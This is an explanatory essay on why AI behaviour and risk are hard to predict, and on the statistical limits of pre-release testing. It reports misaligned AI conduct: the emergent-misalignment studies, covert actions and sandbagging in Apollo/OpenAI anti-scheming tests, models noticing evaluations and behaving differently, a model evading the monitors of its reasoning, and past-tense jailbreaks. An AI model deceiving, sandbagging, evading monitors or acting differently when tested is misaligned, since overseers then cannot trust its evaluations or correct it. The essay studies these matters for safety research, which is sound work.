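In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as abilities that large models have, that small models lack, and that nobody can predict by extrapolating from the small models (quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). They listed 137 of them, according to *Emergence* (2025). One was arithmetic with remainders. Accuracy on it began to climb only once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

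Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in May 2023 that many of these jumps were a mirage produced by the researchers' choice of measure. They argued that, as in the table, steady progress looks like a leap when the score is all-or-nothing but not when it gives partial credit. They also blamed small samples. Model 2 completes about one task in 200, so on a test of 100 tasks it would score zero about six times in ten, and a researcher might conclude that it has no ability.

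Schaeffer and colleagues' case has two weaknesses. First, all-or-nothing scores are often the right ones, since a customer whose program fails at step 29 gains nothing from the first 28. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny this. They claimed that the abilities become more predictable under a different measure. Second, some jumps may survive the change of measure. The same review reports that Du and colleagues found abilities that appear once a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even on continuous measures. They proposed defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears, rather than by model size.

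The dispute over emergent abilities was still unresolved in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter from October, introduces these abilities as one of the most interesting results of scaling, then says that critics contest their suddenness. "Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations", from February, still describes them as surprising even to the designers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp curve alone is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but they plotted their smooth curves after the fact, for tasks that people had already chosen to test.

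Ganguli and colleagues had noted a problem that remains whichever side is right about the curves. People can type anything into a language model, so whole areas of ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to try them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to tell stories, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. GPT-3 already had this ability, but the game's makers would have had no reason to look for it from a graph of loss against size.

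### Emergent misalignment

Developers can also be surprised by what a model tends to do. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without saying so.

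When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice to people who had asked about something else. On a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so the faulty code alone can't have caused it. Nature published a later version of the paper in January 2026, with rates of up to about 50 per cent in a newer model. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, though it comes from fine-tuning, not from a model passing a certain size.

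They also tried to measure how surprising the result was. Before releasing the paper, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. Owain Evans, who led the team, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many people will feel they knew it all along. The ratings may still understate the surprise, because respondents only had to judge outcomes that somebody else had written down. If they had been asked which tests to run on a model fine-tuned on insecure code, they might never have thought to ask it about enslaving humanity.

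OpenAI soon reproduced the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores answers the model writes itself, to reward wrong answers.

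To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest seems to represent a toxic character. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. They argue that although people describe the training as "producing insecure code", it strengthens something in the model closer to "being generally evil". If so, the researchers who failed to predict the result were using the wrong categories, and reasoning more carefully with them would not have helped much.

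Later studies reproduced the effect but found it uneven. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misaligned answers on 168 prompts outside the subject of the training, with eight answers to each. The rates were 26.8 per cent after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5 per cent after finance and 27.3 per cent after sports. These can't be compared directly with the original 20 per cent, because the prompts and grading differ. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly.

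The finding is less alarming for ordinary users than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues deliberately made the training data wrong. When they used wrong answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned only if it was already slightly misaligned or also became slightly incoherent. About 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code. However, a developer could accidentally train a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and a model that learned to do so became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

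In little more than a year, emergent misalignment went from something nobody was testing for to a known unknown with a name, a standard test, a partial explanation and a repair that takes few resources. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature could sometimes be used to detect the problem before it appeared in the model's answers. Researchers learned quickly once they had the first example, but they found it through an experiment rather than by predicting it.

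### Do people know how much AI helps them?

People can also be wrong about a system they use every day. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of how much AI tools speed up skilled programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, most programmers used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

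Take a task that would need 100 minutes without AI. The figures below convert the trial's percentages into minutes for that task.

| Whose figure | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers were slower with AI but still believed, after months of using it, that it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of the AI. According to Fortune, the result also surprised Becker and Rush.

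The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 2 to 39 per cent slower, and the setting was unusually hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including the programmers' over-optimism about AI and the AI's low reliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down programmers in general, and the tools have changed a great deal since the study.

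In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, but the attempt partly failed because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (METR, 2026). Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. In the raw data, returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but says its data are very weak evidence of the size.

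METR then tried other methods, each of which measures something different. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long people would have needed for work that seven of its own staff had done with Claude Code. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the author treats as an upper bound. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of choosing tasks by giving everyone the same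 one. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares only the two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

The same month, METR published its most direct study of a developer, based on 11 weeks its researchers spent at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these reports very weak evidence,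 partly because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. If half the work of improving a model went 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for training to finish, went at the old speed, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)).

The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The result still surprised people, in the opposite direction from the 2025 trial. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating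 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How good are forecasters?

Papers about surprising results can't show how often surprises happen, because hardly anyone writes a paper about a model that behaved as expected. Forecasts that people register in advance are better evidence, because the correct forecasts have to be scored as well as the wrong ones.

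In one of the largest such exercises, 421 people predicted, around the end of 2024, what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared their median predictions with what happened.

| Question | At the time of asking | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
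| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
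| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and research problems were almost exact, even though scores changed a lot during the year. The forecast for hacking was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test, a mistake more about companies than about models. The forecast for revenue was about half the true figure, and the forecast for public concern about technology was more than three times too high.

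Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecast was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Events with a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often, so the last forecast wasn't clearly wrong. Because all three events happened, the error in each forecast is its distance from 1. The average squared error is (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to every question. Three questions are too few to conclude much. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

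Other forecasts have erred in different directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that both subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) had underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long passages. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third among the 421, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

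The AI Futures Project also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, but it graded them itself, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent.

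One of AI 2027's misses came directly from the problem that METR's trial had exposed. The AI Futures Project explained that the scenario started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already helping, because METR had not yet published the trial when AI 2027 appeared. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz was describing the acceleration of AI research as several months ahead of AI 2027. The two judgements use different measures, so they don't strictly conflict. But anyone who had concluded in February that the scenario was simply too fast would have had to reconsider within the year.

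### Which quantities are predictable?

Predictions are most accurate for quantities that researchers have measured many times in the same way. Loss is the clearest case, because each new model adds a point to a line that already covers several orders of magnitude. Scores on established benchmarks are the next most predictable. A good group of forecasters can often predict them to within about ten points a year ahead, although forecasters missed by more on hacking and computer use. Researchers can predict an ability that needs many correct steps to the extent that someone has identified those steps and measured them in weaker models.

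Predictions get much worse when they depend on how people will respond to a model. Revenue depends on customers as well as on benchmark scores, and how much AI speeds up a programmer depends on the project, the time she spends checking the AI's work, and what she would have done without it. More measurement would help, but METR has found it difficult because people who have come to rely on AI don't want to go without it. Researchers therefore lose their comparison group just as the question becomes important.

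Predicting how a model will generalise from its training is even harder, because researchers often don't know which quantity to measure. The survey of 421 people covered benchmarks, risk ratings, revenue and public opinion, but not whether a model trained to write insecure code would start recommending crimes. That result surprised researchers in February 2025, but it isn't reflected in the forecasters' records.

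## What can testing rule out before a model is released?

Testing can show that a specific failure probably occurs below a certain rate, if people use the model much as the testers did. It can't show that the failure never occurs, and it can't put a limit on the rate of failures that nobody is checking for. These limits matter because developers rely heavily on test results when they decide whether to release a model.

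### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the developer of the fictitious coding model tries it on 1,000 machines picked at random from those its customers use, and the model deletes no file that anybody wanted. Let p be the true chance of such a deletion on one machine. The chance that one machine comes through unharmed is 1 − p, and if the machines are independent, the chance that n of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean series becomes. The developer can therefore work out how large p would have to be for a clean series to happen only 5 per cent of the time:

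(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, and log 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So −np ≈ −3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n tests without a deletion, the 95 per cent upper bound on its deletion rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3 per cent. If customers then use the model ten million times, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 deletions. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer can't tell from 1,000 clean tests whether to expect 30,000 deletions, 300 or none.

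Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more tests for the same bound. The developer replaces log 0.05 with log 0.01, which is about −4.6, and the bound becomes 4.6/n. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more tests. To bring the bound down to one deletion in ten million uses at 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need 30 million clean tests, three times as many as the uses it is trying to protect. Running that many is impractical for most tests, and for some failures, such as giving a terrorist working instructions for a weapon, one in ten million may be too many.

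The tests also have to be independent. If the developer runs each of 50 requests 20 times, it has 1,000 results. But if a deletion depends mainly on the wording of the request, the developer has effectively run only 50 tests, and the bound is 3/50, or 6 per cent.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer can learn more from the same tests by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while customers send a popular model billions a day.

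Because a model picks its words partly at random, some fraction of its answers to a repeated query may show an unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this fraction the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will almost always look harmless to someone who tries it once. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small elicitation probabilities, including attempted jailbreaks that the model nearly always refuses.

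Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, so researchers try to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Q(n) estimates the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate Q(1,000) from its results, but it wants to know Q(100,000).

To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the tiny probabilities. They then borrow from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, once the scores are high enough, the share of queries that score above ψ shrinks exponentially as ψ increases. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. If S(ψ) is that share,

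log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They take the ten riskiest queries in the test and fit the line to them by least squares, which gives a and b.

The forecast is an extension of that line. Write q(n) for the score that corresponds to Q(n). By definition, a share 1/n of queries scores above q(n), so −log n = a·q(n) + b, and therefore

q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Turning the score back into a probability gives

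−log Q(n) = e^(−q(n)) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, the right-hand side falls as n grows. Each time the number of queries goes up tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query might have a probability of 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000.

| Queries | Probability for the worst query | −log₁₀ of that probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
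| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | 2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | 1 | Forecast |

The third column halves from each row to the next. A developer that asked each of its 1,000 queries once would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at all, since the worst query has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing it, most of the others have a lower chance, and 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ is 0.1. Yet the developer should expect one query among 100,000 to produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

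To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, then compared each forecast with the actual figure. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

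The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they reassure a developer that ought to worry. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If nearly three quarters of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more on average. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, however, and measured as plain differences between probabilities, they averaged less than 0.02.

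For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or key word, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. They also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and searched them for the key word. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in real use.

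The method is much more useful than the rule of three when a developer can measure elicitation probabilities. But Jones and colleagues tested it only on extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold extrapolation. The fitted line also depends on ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. Most importantly, they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put it to new uses, but they studied neither.

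### Real use differs from the test

The rule of three depends on the same assumption. Suppose the 1,000 machines in the coding model's test were all newly installed, because those are easiest to set up. Suppose also that the model never deletes anything on a new machine, but that 5 per cent of real use takes place on machines full of old work, where it deletes something in one use out of ten. The test will never find a deletion. The overall rate is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent, which means 50,000 deletions in ten million uses instead of the 30,000 that the developer took as its upper limit. Doubling the number of new machines in the test would lower that limit to 15,000, but there would still be 50,000 deletions.

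Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write. The report calls this the "evaluation gap". In one study it describes, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and sympathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. OpenAI's tests also missed the flattery in its April 2025 ChatGPT update. In a second study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers.

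Small changes in wording can get a harmful request past a model's safety training. Researchers have done this by putting the request in the past tense, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, or by writing it in a language that was rare in the training data. A developer that had tested only requests in the present tense might have had a sound upper limit on the model's failure rate for those requests, but the limit would not have applied to requests in the past tense. Testers can check for a trick once someone has published it, but there is no complete list of the ways to phrase a request.

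A developer could predict its model's failures better if it knew which features of a task cause them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares this to the high jump. A coach can predict what will happen at three metres if she knows that an athlete clears any bar up to two metres and none above it, but not if she knows only that the athlete has cleared 85 per cent of all attempts. The paper argues that an organisation can more easily use a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. A deletion rate measured on test machines is like the 85 per cent. To predict deletions, the developer needs to know, for example, that the model deletes files only when two folders have similar names, and it will find this only if it thinks of measuring how similar the names are.

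### Abilities that a weak test misses

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure shows only that the testers did not bring the ability out with the tools and time they had. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 5 per cent of its attempts. Testers who let it try once will probably see it fail. A user who lets the same model try 50 times, and has a program that recognises a correct solution, has about a 92 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if the attempts are independent.

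Players of AI Dungeon found one of GPT-3's abilities in much this way after release. The gap has probably widened as models have begun to work with tools over many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as if a user were asking a question. Such a test reveals little about what a model can do with a computer and a whole night to work. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computing power on each answer, so an evaluation that allows less than a determined user would pay for is likely to understate the model's abilities.

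Some of the most important abilities are the hardest to test directly, because the test itself could be dangerous. An evaluator might have to start building a biological weapon to find out whether a model can help someone build one, so testers use substitutes. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by having participants work with it on two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 people on the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

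That low score was one reason to think the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. But the card also says that the teams had "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily the model's fault. With better tools, the same model might have scored higher. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model stayed below the threshold, but he doubted that this kind of exercise would give warning before somebody found a way around the models' weaknesses.

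Developers can respond to this doubt by adding safeguards when a test is inconclusive, without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. This works well only for dangers that developers already suspect, because they have to think of an ability before they can judge whether a test has ruled it out.

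### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which researchers showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. All the models guessed "test" too often. The study shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

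Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured that with OpenAI in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to follow rules against covert actions, such as lying, sabotaging work or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. They counted how often the models took covert actions and how often the models' written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing them. The table gives the figures from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

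| Model | Covert actions, before and after training | Mentions of a test, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% and 0.4% | 2.3% and 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% and 0.3% | 0.9% and 5.5% |

The training may have made the models more honest, or it may have made them better at noticing a test and behaving well during it. In further experiments on o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI established that reasoning about a test reduces covert actions, so the second explanation accounts for some of the improvement. On these figures it can't account for most of it, since o3 mentioned a test in only 4.5 per cent of samples and its covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. But a model may recognise a test without writing so. The researchers also compared early and late versions of a model from a separate OpenAI training run, which was meant only to improve abilities and included no safety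 training. Mentions of a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent, which suggests that models become more aware of tests as a by-product of becoming more capable.

Newer models continue this trend. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI, in its November 2026 system card, reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that the newer model was better in some tests at evading the programs that monitor a model's written reasoning. Researchers measure evaluation awareness largely from that same reasoning, so the evasion makes the awareness finding harder to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz reads the safety report for Google's latest model as showing much higher awareness than before, with mixed evidence on whether it changes the results. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more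 capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic adds that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

If a model behaved well whenever it noticed a test, only the tests it didn't notice would be informative. If it noticed 800 of the 1,000 tests, the rule of three would apply only to the other 200, and the bound would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. Nobody can make this correction with confidence, because nobody knows exactly which tests a model has noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

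The correction also assumes that models behave better when they notice a test, but the best direct comparison found the opposite. In November 2026 the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a safety test called "Respect warnings" with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real use.

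According to Hsu and Arnesen, the results depended on what the model thought the test was for. When models correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. They succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides orders in a file or web page that the model reads. A model that mistook the warning for a planted order would have had a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample. Even so, their result means that evaluation awareness can make a model look either better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct for it just by assuming that the model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in the test.

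Other researchers think a model's awareness of being tested often has little effect on its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who describe noticing a test and acting on it as separate abilities that vary independently. OpenAI, however, says that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. These findings can all be true of different models and tests. The size of the effect is therefore a known unknown that a developer has to measure again for each new model.

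Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models can tell a particular evaluation from real use, so that a developer can find out which of its tests are the most obvious. But OpenAI says that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models may detect inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations if the simulated replies from tools don't quite fit. Researchers have also altered a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. But they had trained that model to behave differently in tests, and the technique requires access to a model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have.

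### Faulty tests and graders

A test can also measure the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are named after. Multiple-choice questions are one cause, because a model can find the answer by a shortcut. Guessing also raises scores, so a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 62.5 per cent on average. Other faults lower the score. If 10 of the 100 problems in a coding benchmark have automatic checks that reject correct programs, a perfect programmer will score 90. If the organisation that runs a benchmark keeps its data and methods private, outsiders can't tell which kind of fault affects the scores.

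For a safety test, the fault that matters most is a grader who overlooks failures. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Suppose it notices a fraction s of the failures that occur. The chance of one test looking clean is now 1 − sp, and the same steps as before give

p ≈ 3/(sn)

If the coding model's grader detects one harmful deletion in three, 1,000 tests that look clean are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.9 per cent, or 90,000 harmful deletions in ten million uses. A developer can estimate s, the share of failures the grader detects, by planting known failures among the results and counting how many it flags. This is possible for deletions because the developer knows what a harmful deletion looks like.

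### A test needs a named behaviour

If the grader isn't looking for a behaviour and wouldn't notice it, s is zero, and the formula gives no bound however many tests the developer runs. For the two copies of the coding model that undo each other's work, the grader doesn't even have a test run to look at.

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues has the same requirement. It starts with a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour, and each elicitation probability is the share of answers that do. They could forecast how often a model would reveal a recipe because they had written down the recipe beforehand. If they had fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024, before anyone had described emergent misalignment, they could have forecast the rate of security holes accurately without learning that the model would also say it wanted to enslave humanity.

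RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI builds its fixed tests around safety problems it already knows about, such as models that get round restrictions, mislead users or act without permission. These tests allow the company to compare generations of models and check whether a repair has worked. OpenAI wrote that it wants to know how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test", so it also monitors real use and runs other AI systems that search for faults. Such a search can find new faults, but RBC-Ukraine notes that it doesn't show how often they occur in practice. Whether anyone can estimate the probability of kinds of failure that no search has yet found is a separate statistical problem.

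A tester can meet this requirement without listing every failure in advance. If she reads transcripts with an open mind, she can notice something nobody had listed, and a broad description such as "takes an action the user would object to" covers many failures she couldn't have listed one by one. Such a description raises s above zero for those failures, but it doesn't make s high, and she can't measure s by planting examples of failures she hasn't imagined.

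Careful developers word their conclusions accordingly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". Readers need to know how long and how skilfully people searched before they can draw a conclusion about the model from that result. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had set out to measure how well the models could hack, and they learned about alignment from behaviour they had not planned to test.

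## Can a probability be put on a danger nobody has described?

An unknown unknown gets no share of the probability, just as the European roulette player gave none to the 00 because he had never heard of it. Suppose a customer of the fictitious coding model loses some work, and the developer's engineers can think of only two causes. They give a probability of 0.6 to an ambiguous request from the customer and 0.4 to a misread folder name. That leaves nothing for a cause they haven't thought of, such as two copies of the model undoing each other's changes.

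More evidence will not correct this by itself. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the engineers collected logs for a year, they would only shift probability between their two causes.

### The catch-all

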